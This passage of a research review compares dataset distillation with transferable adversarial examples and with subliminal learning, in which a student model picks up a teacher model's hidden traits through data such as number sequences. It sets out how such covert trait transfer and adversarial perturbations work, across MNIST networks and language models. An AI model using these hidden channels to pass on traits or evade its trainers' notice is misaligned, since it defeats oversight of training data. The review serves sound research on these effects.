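Matching the teacher's architecture to the student's doesn't necessarily help. *Taming Diffusion for Dataset Distillation with High Representativeness* (2025) tested several combinations of teacher and student on ImageNet-1K at 10 images per class. An EfficientNet-B0 student reached 42.0% with a teacher of its own architecture and 50.3% with a ResNet18 teacher. These roles may be reversed, because Su and colleagues list some of the same baseline scores with teacher and student swapped. If so, a ResNet18 student reached 50.3% with an EfficientNet-B0 teacher and 44.2% with a ResNet18 teacher, so matching the architectures wasn't best under either reading.

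Even the batch size can change how architectures compare. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* reduced it from 100 to 50 when training on a distilled ImageNet-1K set with 50 images per class. Accuracy fell by more than 15 points on MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-B0, 3 to 4 points on two larger ResNets, and about 1 point on a vision transformer, while it rose slightly on a Swin Transformer. Comparing networks at a single batch size can therefore produce a gap of 10 points or more that is not caused by the architecture used for distillation.

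## A comparison case: adversarial examples that transfer

Adversarial examples are an older case of images that, like distilled images, carry information that people can't readily see and that some networks use much better than others. An adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change, or perturbation, computed to make a classifier err. A perturbed photograph of a dog may look unchanged to a person, while a network labels it a cat. Researchers have known for more than a decade that perturbations computed on one network often cause errors in other networks, including those with different architectures and training images. They call this adversarial transfer.

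Distilled images and adversarial examples both come from an optimizer that adjusts pixels using a network's gradients, so comparing them may help explain why some hidden signals work across architectures and others don't.

### Predictive features that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that perturbations transfer because networks learn the same features from the same kind of data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to average zero. With two classes labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

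$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It predicts the class of ordinary images, but a change too small for people to notice can make it indicate the wrong class. Standard training selects features only for their usefulness, so networks learn both robust and non-robust ones. If a faint pattern is common in photographs of cats, many networks will learn it, and adding that pattern to a photograph of a dog may cause all of them to misclassify it.

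### Learning from apparently mislabeled images

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost every label looks wrong. They picked a target class for each training image, perturbed the image so that a trained ResNet50 would tend to assign it to that class, and replaced the true label with the target. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations changed pixel values by less than 1% of their range on average. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on the standard set of unmodified, correctly labeled photographs.

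In one version, the target classes were random, so the visible content gave almost no information about the new label. In the other, every class received the label of the next class in the list, so all the cat images were labeled "deer". A network that learned from the visible content of this second version would get nearly every ordinary test image wrong. The table gives test accuracies in percent. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs, birds and insects.

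| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, next class's label | 43.7 | 64.4 |

All four results on perturbed images are far above the 10% or 11% expected from guessing. The 43.7% is especially striking because the images' visible content favored the wrong answer. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network by the shifted labels, counting "deer" as correct for a cat, it reached only 16.2%. Networks trained on the two kinds of perturbed data scored 55% and 44% on a newer CIFAR-10 test set that other researchers collected.

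As a control, they repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on a network trained to resist them. Perturbations of this size rarely change such a network's predictions, so they should add few misleading features. Accuracy fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted ones. In the shifted case, the new network scored 65.5% when measured against the shifted labels, which shows that it had mostly learned the visible content.

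### Do the same images teach other architectures?

The accuracies above come from ResNet50s trained on images perturbed with another ResNet50, so they show transfer to new starting weights. To study architecture, Ilyas and colleagues trained five different networks on the CIFAR-10 images with shifted labels. They also measured how often perturbations computed on the ResNet50 fooled normally trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that learned more from the mislabeled images were also more easily fooled. This held when they counted only errors in which the network chose the intended class.

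Five architectures and one source network are a small sample, but the shared-features explanation predicts this relationship. The explanation also allows for differences between architectures. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that only certain architectures may be able to learn some of these features.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a related experiment that is closer to dataset distillation. They optimized each new image until its features in the ResNet50's last layer matched those of a real photograph, and gave it that photograph's label. Training on these images gave 87.7% accuracy when the optimization began from unrelated photographs and 45.6% when it began from noise. They report that other architectures gave the same results, and conclude that the images don't simply encode the ResNet50's weights.

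They contrast this with dataset distillation, which they say encodes particular weights directly in the images. That description fits the images Wang and colleagues made for a single fixed initialization better than it fits later distilled images, which researchers optimize over many random initializations.

### Replies to the feature explanation

Some of the accuracy with random labels comes from features that people could recognize. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabeling removes its correlation with the label, but a small perturbation toward "cat" can raise its value slightly and restore a weak correlation. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) attributes at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy to this effect. The version with shifted labels largely avoids the problem because its robust features still point to the wrong class.

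*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that networks can learn from wrong labels on unperturbed images. Wallace trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, reaching 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labeled with its wrong predictions. A new ResNet18 trained on these images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace sees both experiments as indirect knowledge distillation, in which the labels pass on what the first network has learned.

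Engstrom and colleagues accept this if it means the second network learns the first one's features. A network that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass a frog, and the second network can learn the same association from that mistake. They rule out the second network copying the first one's weights, since their results hold across architectures. Wallace's result weakens the case that perturbations are necessary for this kind of learning, but it doesn't explain why other networks can learn from only some perturbations.

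*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides the clearest evidence on that question. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fooled one ResNet18 at least 98% of the time but hardly ever fooled new ones. He then repeated the experiment with shifted labels, using two ways of limiting the perturbation's size.

| Size limit | Perturbations | Fool a new ResNet18 | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
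|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel value | Ordinary | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Each pixel value | Non-transferring | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Whole image | Ordinary | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Whole image | Non-transferring | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

The perturbations that didn't transfer also taught new networks nothing useful about the true classes. Nakkiran calls them bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network. In his other example, a network learns to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones. A simple classifier can do this even under very large perturbations, but a ResNet18 that has fitted some wrong labels in the training set fails under tiny ones. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist and report that Nakkiran's non-transferring data fall on the trend line from their five architectures.

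Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both results and proposed a way to tell the two kinds of perturbation apart. They train four more networks of the same design from different random starts, average their predictions, and compute

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between ordinary images of the two classes}}.$$

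Here $\tilde f$ is the average prediction and $JS$ is a distance between two sets of class probabilities. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the other networks' predictions about as much as they differ between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 indicates a bug. Bugs made up a sizable share of very small successful perturbations, while most larger ones used shared features. The score compares only networks of one architecture, so it can't show whether a feature is useful to other architectures.

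Augmentation also easily undoes bugs, the perturbations designed not to transfer. After random flips, crops, rotations and color changes, 86% of images with these perturbations went back to their correct class, while ordinary perturbations still produced the intended class 95% of the time. Similarly, leaving out augmentation in LGM, the gradient-matching method for pre-trained models, lowered accuracy much more on other models than on the one used for distillation.

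Other replies question how separate or useful the hidden features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a harder test. If non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to use them alone to learn good general representations, not just to classify one dataset.

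### When perturbations fail to transfer

Adversarial examples can transfer poorly even between networks trained for the same task. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, 2026) trained 60 networks to recognize manipulated images of faces, using every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training images. They then tested perturbations computed on each network against every other network, for a total of 3,540 ordered pairs. They computed perturbations in two ways, and both had an average success rate of over 99% on the source network. On the other networks, the average was only 7.2% for one method and 19.5% for the other.

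The next table shows how much transfer rose, in percentage points, when two networks shared one property, with the others held fixed. The second method requires perturbations to keep working after small shifts, rotations and noise.

| Shared property | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pre-training | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
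| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

Architecture clearly matters, but with the second method, shared pre-training and training images matter more. The feature explanation predicts this, because networks that learn from the same images have more features in common. The averages are low partly because many pairs had trained on different types of manipulation. Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much transfer varies between training runs.

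Sharing an architecture is neither sufficient nor necessary for adversarial examples to transfer. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports weak transfer between networks of the same architecture when only one of them had been trained to resist perturbations, while resistant networks could share weaknesses across architectures. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that perturbations computed on resistant networks transfer better, both within and between convolutional networks and transformers. *Shared Vulnerabilities* also cautions that high transfer scores don't require shared features, because a large perturbation may damage the image enough to make any network misclassify it.

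Transfer also depends on what is perturbed. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) considers two networks that compute the same function from different internal features. The first is $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second has features $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and last-layer weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. $Q$ cancels, so both networks give the same output for every image, and any perturbed image that fools one also fools the other.

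By contrast, adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the internal features changes the first network's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and $\delta$ is the most damaging choice for the first network, the effect on the second averages zero. Its typical size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the effect on the first, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions.

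Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in ten ResNet18s that differed only in their random seed. Image perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the source network, or slightly less well, while perturbations of internal features mostly failed. Internal perturbations did transfer between language models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. Those models had closely aligned features, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

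### Why distilled images are less portable

A distilled image is an input too, but its purpose is to change a network's weights, and that effect depends on internal features. Gupta and colleagues don't discuss training, but their example extends to it. Suppose both networks take one small gradient step on their last layer, using a distilled image $s$ with label $y$ and squared error. With learning rate $\eta$, their outputs for another image $x$ change by

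$$-\eta\,(f(s)-y)\;\phi(x)^{\top}\phi(s) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\eta\,(f(s)-y)\;\phi(x)^{\top}(QQ^{\top})^{-1}\phi(s).$$

These are equal if $Q$ is a rotation, but generally not if it stretches some features more than others. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions, and misclassify the same adversarial examples, yet learn different things from the same training image. Networks with different architectures have even less in common.

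The two signals also come from different stages of learning. Ilyas and colleagues computed perturbations on a network fully trained on all the real data, so they could use features that predict the class in real photographs and that many networks learn. Matching objectives instead fit a few images to the course of one network's training. Other architectures can still recognize most trajectory-matching images, so the contrast is only partial.

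The difference in dataset size seriously confounds this comparison. Ilyas and colleagues used about 50,000 perturbed CIFAR-10 images to reach 63.3% accuracy, while a ConvNet reaches about the same accuracy with 100 images distilled by trajectory matching. With thousands of images per class, each image needs to carry only a weak signal, and quirks specific to single images can average out, whereas each of the 100 distilled images has to carry far more signal.

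Perturbations may therefore transfer between architectures partly because there are so many examples, particularly since the cross-architecture gap also shrinks as distilled datasets grow. Training on 100 perturbed and relabeled photographs would probably give accuracy close to guessing, because even 100 correctly labeled ones give a ConvNet only 26%. A fairer test would make both kinds of dataset at an intermediate size, such as 5,000 images, and compare how much accuracy each loses on a new architecture.

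## Hidden trait transfer: theorem and small networks

Training data can carry a hidden signal that, in the simplest cases, works only on networks with the same starting weights as the one that produced it. Adversarial perturbations, by contrast, often fool networks other than the one they were made for. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered such signals in language models in *Subliminal Learning*. They prompted a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on them. The copy's preference for owls rose substantially, although it was trained only on numbers. In hidden trait transfer, which they call subliminal learning, the model trained on the data (the student) acquires a trait of the model that wrote it (the teacher), even though the data has no visible connection to that trait. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language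 models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

To help explain the effect, Cloud and colleagues proved a general theorem about neural networks and tested the idea on a small digit classifier.

### One small step toward the teacher

The theorem assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss, such as its error on a task. The student then takes one small gradient step toward the teacher's outputs, on any inputs. As Madl notes in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student's step either moves it toward the teacher or is perpendicular to the teacher's step.

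The core of the proof takes a few lines. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the outputs that the student imitates, and let $d$ be the teacher's weight change. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. For a small $d$, the teacher's outputs are

$$f(x;\theta_0 + d) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J d.$$

The student's own outputs are still $f(x;\theta_0)$, so it differs from the teacher by $Jd$. If its loss is half the squared difference, the gradient is $-J^{\top}Jd$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

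$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top} J d, \qquad d \cdot \Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\,\lVert J d \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The inner product is a square, so it can't be negative for any input. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for that input. For a batch of inputs, the inner product is an average of such squares.

To first order, the student's step also lowers the loss $L$ on the teacher's task or leaves it unchanged, although the student never computes $L$. If the teacher's step was $d = -\varepsilon \nabla L(\theta_0)$, the student's step changes $L$ by about $-(\eta/\varepsilon)\lVert Jd \rVert^2$.

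The shared start matters at two points in this derivation. Both networks have the same outputs before training, so the difference between them consists only of what the teacher has learned. They also have the same Jacobian, which is why the inner product is a square. If the starts differ, the student's step is instead

$$\Delta\theta_S \approx \eta\, J_S^{\top}\big(J_T d + f_T(x) - f_S(x)\big),$$

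where $f_T$ and $f_S$ are the two networks' outputs before training, and $J_T$ and $J_S$ are their Jacobians. The difference $f_T - f_S$ has nothing to do with the teacher's training, and $J_S^{\top}J_T d$ can point toward $d$ or away from it. If the architectures differ as well, $d$ isn't even a direction in the student's weight space. The theorem doesn't cover these pairs, so it neither predicts transfer between them nor rules it out. It also doesn't give the size of the effect or cover long training runs.

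### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues' digit classifier has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on MNIST using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial random weights and trains on images of random noise to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs. Its training uses no digit images, labels or digit outputs from the teacher. On real digits, the student's own digit outputs are right more than half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

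Other researchers have reproduced this. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) used two hidden layers of 512 units and 60,000 new noise images in each of five epochs, and the student reached 54.3%. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) used smaller hidden layers and got an average of 55.3% over 100 random seeds. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%, so a single run is weak evidence of how strong the effect is.

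The effect disappears when the student and teacher start from different weights. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained a student network with one hidden layer, which reached 75.2% accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it didn't. An untrained student scored 8.4%. Madl also found chance-level accuracy when the initializations differed.

A very small network shows how transfer can fail when the student's weights differ from the teacher's. Suppose the network has one hidden value $h$, which starts at 1, a digit output equal to $h$ and an auxiliary output equal to $2h$. Training raises the teacher's digit output to 1.5, so its auxiliary output rises from 2 to 3. If a student with the same starting weights is trained to match the 3, its $h$ rises to 1.5, and so does its digit output. But if the student's auxiliary output is $-2h$, $h$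 must fall to −1.5 to produce a 3. The student then matches the teacher's auxiliary output, but its digit output has fallen from 1 to −1.5 instead of rising to 1.5.

Li and colleagues' formula covers the general case. Let $W_z$ and $W_h$ be the weights that turn the last hidden features into digit outputs and auxiliary outputs. If the teacher takes one step on a digit $x_o$ and the student takes one step on a noise image $x_u$, the student's digit outputs for $x_o$ change by

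$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^{\top}\, \nabla_z \ell, \qquad M = W_z\, K(x_o, x_u)\, W_h^{\top}.$$

Here $\eta_T$ is the teacher's learning rate, $\nabla_z\ell$ is the gradient of its loss with respect to the digit outputs, and $K$ is the tangent kernel of the hidden features. The matrix $MM^{\top}$ has no negative eigenvalues, so to first order the change can't raise the loss on the digit.

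When the two networks start from different initializations, $MM^{\top}$ becomes $M_S M_T^{\top}$, with one factor from each network. The random auxiliary weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so each entry of $M$ averages zero over random draws. If the networks are independent, the product also averages zero. Li and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their formula and explains why accuracy falls to chance. The three auxiliary numbers contain information about digits only in combination with the random weights that produced them.

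Class outputs don't have this problem, because "ship" is the same output in every network. That probably explains why networks in *DD-Ranking* learned from pure noise with a teacher's soft labels. Cloud and colleagues compare their experiment with an older one by Hinton and others, in which a student also learned from a teacher's class outputs and could recognize the digit 3 without training on any 3s.

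Identical weights may not be necessary even for small networks. According to the abstract of the *Nature* version, the effect occurs between base models that are the same "(or behaviourally matched)", and the paper reportedly includes transfer between MNIST networks with different initializations. Matching the two networks' behavior before training would remove the term $f_T - f_S$ from the student's step, though their Jacobians could still differ.

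### What determines how much transfers

The theorem allows any inputs, but some transfer much more than others. In Li and colleagues' tests, random noise worked best, real digits transferred less, and constant images did even worse or failed. They argue that noise activates more of the network's directions than digits do. That is plausible, but their own formula seems to favor training on digits, because $M$ should be large when the training image and the test digit have similar gradients.

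Madl measured the effect of inputs more systematically with 54 kinds of noise. Before training each student, he computed the cosine between its first step and the teacher's total weight change, which he calls coverage. Coverage predicted the students' final accuracy well, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but the length of the first step did not. In one test, he kept the strength of the noise constant and varied its pattern from nearly uniform brightness to full-range noise. Coverage rose from 0.012 to 0.042 and accuracy from 12% to 54%.

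He also predicted the accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, and the predictions were off by 6 points on average. For the noise that contained only fine detail, the prediction from coverage was 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, although he had expected little transfer because digits are smooth shapes.

The number of auxiliary outputs also limits transfer, since the rank of $MM^{\top}$ can't exceed it. Li and colleagues found that accuracy rose sharply as they increased the number from one to between five and ten, then leveled off, with a maximum of about 83%. In a forum post, zroe1 (*zroe1's shortform*) reports that a student learns roughly as many directions in its last hidden layer as there are auxiliary outputs.

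The shared hidden layers do the work. When Li and colleagues trained only those layers, the student still reached 73.1%. Training only the auxiliary output weights left it at 8.4%, as it must, because those weights don't affect the digit outputs. Chauhan and Shah found the first layer especially important. Freezing it lowered accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer lowered it only to 38.2%. (The baseline is lower than their 54.3% because these runs used other random seeds.)

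They also gave the student new random weights for only the auxiliary outputs, which lowered accuracy by 26.3 points, to about 16%. They call this result well above chance and the 15.2% result close to chance, but the two are nearly the same. Both fit the formula, in which new auxiliary weights remove the guarantee that transfer helps.

### Larger steps and longer training

The teacher in these experiments takes hundreds of steps, far more than the theorem assumes. Chauhan and Shah varied the teacher's learning rate, training it for five epochs each time, to see how far its weights can move before transfer stops. The table gives accuracies in percent.

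| Teacher's learning rate | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 75.5 | 43.2 |
| 0.0001 | 91.9 | 56.8 |
| 0.001 | 96.2 | 49.9 |
| 0.003 | 96.6 | 27.5 |
| 0.01 | 94.8 | 10.4 |

The student did best with a learning rate of 0.0001, at which the teacher's first-layer weights had changed by 41% of their original size, so transfer doesn't require a tiny step. At 0.01, however, transfer disappeared, even though the teacher was still accurate and its auxiliary outputs contained almost as much information about the digits (1.79 bits, compared with 1.84 at 0.0003). The student evidently couldn't use that information once the teacher had moved too far from their shared starting point.

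Chauhan and Shah attribute this to a loss of alignment between the networks' hidden features. They measure alignment with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two sets of features have the same structure. When they moved the student's starting weights gradually away from the teacher's, CKA and accuracy fell together (correlation 0.98), so transfer depends on how close the starting weights are, not only on whether they are identical. In the learning-rate test, though, CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89 while accuracy collapsed, so CKA may not capture everything that matters.

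The first-order argument also extends to later steps. When the student has weights $\theta$ and the teacher has weights $\theta_T$, the student's next step is approximately $\eta J^{\top}J(\theta_T - \theta)$, with $J$ computed at the student's current weights. The inner product of this step with the remaining displacement $\theta_T - \theta$ is again a square. As long as the two networks stay close enough for the approximation to hold, each small step moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. This does not guarantee progress on the digit task, because the direction that helps with digits can change during training.

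At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient that the student followed with the gradient that would have improved its digit classification. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075. Two random directions in a network with 270,000 weights typically have a cosine of about 0.002, positive or negative. Almost all of each update therefore goes toward matching the auxiliary outputs, but the small part that helps with digits adds up over nearly 300 steps.

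To test whether this small alignment causes the transfer, they removed the component of the student's gradient that helped digit classification whenever it was positive. Accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence, but the intervention removed the component only when it helped classification and kept it when it hurt. Removing it on every step would be a fairer test.

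They also tried liminal training, a proposed defense that keeps the student's outputs close to their original values early in training. It reduced the alignment during the first epoch, but the student still reached 49.0%.

Li and colleagues explain the weak but persistent alignment by splitting each step's effect into three parts. The first never raises the loss on a given digit. The other two come from changes in the Jacobian during training and from the teacher's steps on other digits. Li and colleagues assume without proof that these two are noise that averages out, and Kitkana and Arora's measurements are consistent with that assumption.

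The choice of optimizer is another departure from the theorem. Chauhan and Shah used Adam, as did Kitkana and Arora. Adam rescales the update to each weight separately, so the inner product with $d$ is no longer a square and could be negative. This makes little difference in small networks, since Madl got the same pattern with plain gradient descent. It may matter more in language models, where Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that traits transferred with adaptive optimizers such as Adam but not with plain gradient descent.

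### Other traits and small transformers

In the MNIST experiment, the trait is the ability to classify digits. Madl ruled out the possibility that the noise itself teaches this ability by training teachers on scrambled labels, so that they assigned each digit the wrong label. Students that shared the teacher's initialization learned the same scrambled labels, so they inherit what the teacher learned whether or not it is correct.

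He also repeated the coverage test on a small transformer with two attention blocks. Coverage still predicted which noise would transfer more among students with the same random seed, but the correlation was much weaker, at 0.45. This experiment did not test transfer between architectures.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports trait transfer between small language models that began pre-training from different random weights. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a sufficient but not a necessary condition for transfer. The paper also found that some publicly released models that were supposed to have different initial weights had the same ones.

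Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest an explanation in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that could reconcile the two results. A teacher encodes its trait in data through nearly random connections in its weights, and the student must share these connections to recover the trait. If training on similar data doesn't produce the same connections in both networks, the connections have to come from a shared initialization. By the same logic, two networks could transfer a trait without a shared initialization if pre-training gave them enough structure in common. The MNIST networks have no pre-training to provide that structure.

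### Compared with images distilled for one start

Wang and colleagues' fixed-start images and the teacher's auxiliary outputs both rely on how data move the weights near a particular starting point. In the earlier linear example, the synthetic input is the displacement from the known start to the optimum. In the theorem, the teacher's outputs contain $Jd$, the teacher's displacement multiplied by the network's derivatives. Wang and colleagues also observed that distilled data for random starts work only if those starts have similar local conditions, such as output values and gradient sizes, a requirement that a shared start meets exactly.

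Distilled images are optimized for their effect on a network's weights, whereas a teacher's outputs affect the student's weights only as a by-product. Training on distilled images is therefore much more efficient. Wang and colleagues' network reached about 94% on MNIST after three updates on ten images distilled for a fixed initialization. Chauhan and Shah's student reached 54.3% after more than a thousand updates on 300,000 noise images. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but that is unlikely to explain much of a gap this large.

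The information is also in a different place. Wang and colleagues' method stores it in the pixels and uses ordinary class names as labels. In the noise experiment the inputs are random, so everything the student learns about digits comes from the three numbers attached to each image. Sucholutsky and Schonlau's method falls in between because it also optimizes the labels.

The signal is less fragile in one respect because it is a by-product. Wang and colleagues' images suit one short, specific training run. The noise images can come in any order, and the student can draw new ones every epoch, because each batch moves it toward the same teacher.

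Averaging over random starts also affects the two signals differently. Images distilled this way still work fairly well on MNIST, since some pixel patterns push the output for "7" in a useful direction in most networks. Auxiliary outputs have no such common pattern, because their relation to the digits is random in every new network. When Chauhan and Shah trained a student on the combined outputs of several teachers with different starts, the teachers' signals canceled and the transfer disappeared, although each teacher's outputs contained a similar amount of information about the digits.

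Dataset distillation also has a deliberate goal, since the person doing it chooses the task that the network will learn. In hidden trait transfer, the student can pick up a trait without anyone choosing it, even one that the person training the student doesn't know the teacher has.

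## Hidden trait transfer between different language models

In the MNIST experiments, students whose starting weights were unrelated to the teacher's performed no better than chance. But pre-training could give two different language models enough in common for a trait to pass between them. Cloud and colleagues tested this in 2025 and mostly found no transfer. Several papers from 2026 found some, though it was usually much weaker than between copies of one model.

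### The original tests

Cloud and colleagues gave teacher models a favorite animal, had them write number sequences, and trained student models on those sequences. They paired teachers with students built on the same base model and on different ones, with at least five runs per pairing, each using a different animal. A GPT-4.1 nano student picked up the favorite animal of a GPT-4.1 nano teacher, but a student based on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, did not. Preferences also generally failed to transfer between different OpenAI models.

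The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which did pass on preferences. Cloud and colleagues say this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. If so, the exception supports the shared-base condition, but outsiders can't inspect the weights to check.

They write that students with a different base "do not reliably" show the preference, which is weaker than saying that they never do. With about five runs per pair, an increase of a point or two could easily go unnoticed. Later papers often state a shared base as a strict requirement anyway. For example, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) cite this result in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* and say that the teacher and student must share a base model.

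### Changing one property at a time

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* separately studies the properties that copies of a model share. It uses variants of Pythia-160M, a small open model with 160 million weights, and of OLMo-1B, which has about a billion. Some variants have the same initial weights but were trained on the same text in a different order, and others have different initial weights. The researchers had to retrain two Pythia models to get initial weights that really differed.

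Each teacher was fine-tuned to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal. The teacher then generated number sequences, and a student trained on 10,000 of them. Each student was scored on the probability it gave to that animal as the next word, and compared with control students trained on numbers from an unmodified model. The table shows how many students scored higher than every control, and how much the preference typically rose among those students.

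| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
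| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B | 14% | 2.5 |

Every count is well above chance. Between Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B, 774 students beat every control. Randomly reshuffling which students counted as controls gave 229 or fewer in 95% of cases. Transfer therefore does not require models to share initial weights, training text, size or architecture.

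Most of the effects are small, however, and the medians leave out all the students that didn't beat the controls. A rise of 0.8 points can still double a preference, because the Pythia-160M models gave these animals probabilities of only about 0.1% to 1.2% before fine-tuning. A few students showed much larger rises, up to 61 points between Pythia models that shared neither initial weights nor data order, and up to 19 points between Pythia and OLMo. These are the best results from a large search over training settings. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, although weaker transfer was detectable much earlier.

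It isn't clear which shared property helps transfer most. Sharing initial weights helped more than sharing the data order among Pythia models, but less than sharing the training text among OLMo models. Traits transferred between Pythia and OLMo about as well as between two unrelated Pythia models, so changing the architecture made surprisingly little difference once the base models already differed. But Pythia and OLMo are both transformers with similar tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads, so this is a smaller change than moving from a ConvNet to a vision transformer.

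Swapping the teacher and student can also change the amount of transfer considerably. The researchers tested every teacher-student pairing of checkpoints from different points in a model's pre-training. Some checkpoints made good teachers but poor students, and others the reverse. Within each of 13 such grids of Pythia checkpoints, multiplying a teacher score by a student score, with a correction for how close the checkpoints were, explained 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer. Transfer between two models may therefore fail because one is a poor teacher or the other is a poor student, and not because they are mismatched.

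### Larger chat models

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tested transfer with more data and larger models. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love cats, had it write one million number sequences, and fine-tuned a Qwen student and a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct student on them. The Llama student named the cat as its favorite animal in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent of answers afterward. The Qwen student did so in 57% to 80% of answers after training, depending on the settings.

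Each of those settings had only one run. Two runs per student with 200,000 sequences, five times as much data, showed the same gap. The comparison lacks a Llama student trained on numbers written by Llama, which would show how readily Llama picks up hidden traits in general. Other studies disagree about this. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no hidden trait transfer with Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe got Llama students that named the teacher's animal almost every time.

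In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the transfer of a skill instead of a preference. They trained a Qwen3.6-35B-A3B teacher to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, then had it answer ordinary instructions unrelated to counting. Training on 11,000 of these answers raised a Qwen student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when only the attention layers of the teacher and student were trained. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B reached 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers, compared with 9.3% for a control trained on answers from an unmodified Qwen and 9.8% for Nemotron without any training.

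Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on counting questions, so it can learn the task. But it started at about 9%, the score expected from guessing among 11 equally common answers, while Qwen already had some counting ability that the hidden signal could strengthen. Nemotron might also have failed to acquire the skill from a Nemotron teacher, and testing this control would make the negative result much more informative.

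The table puts the tests side by side.

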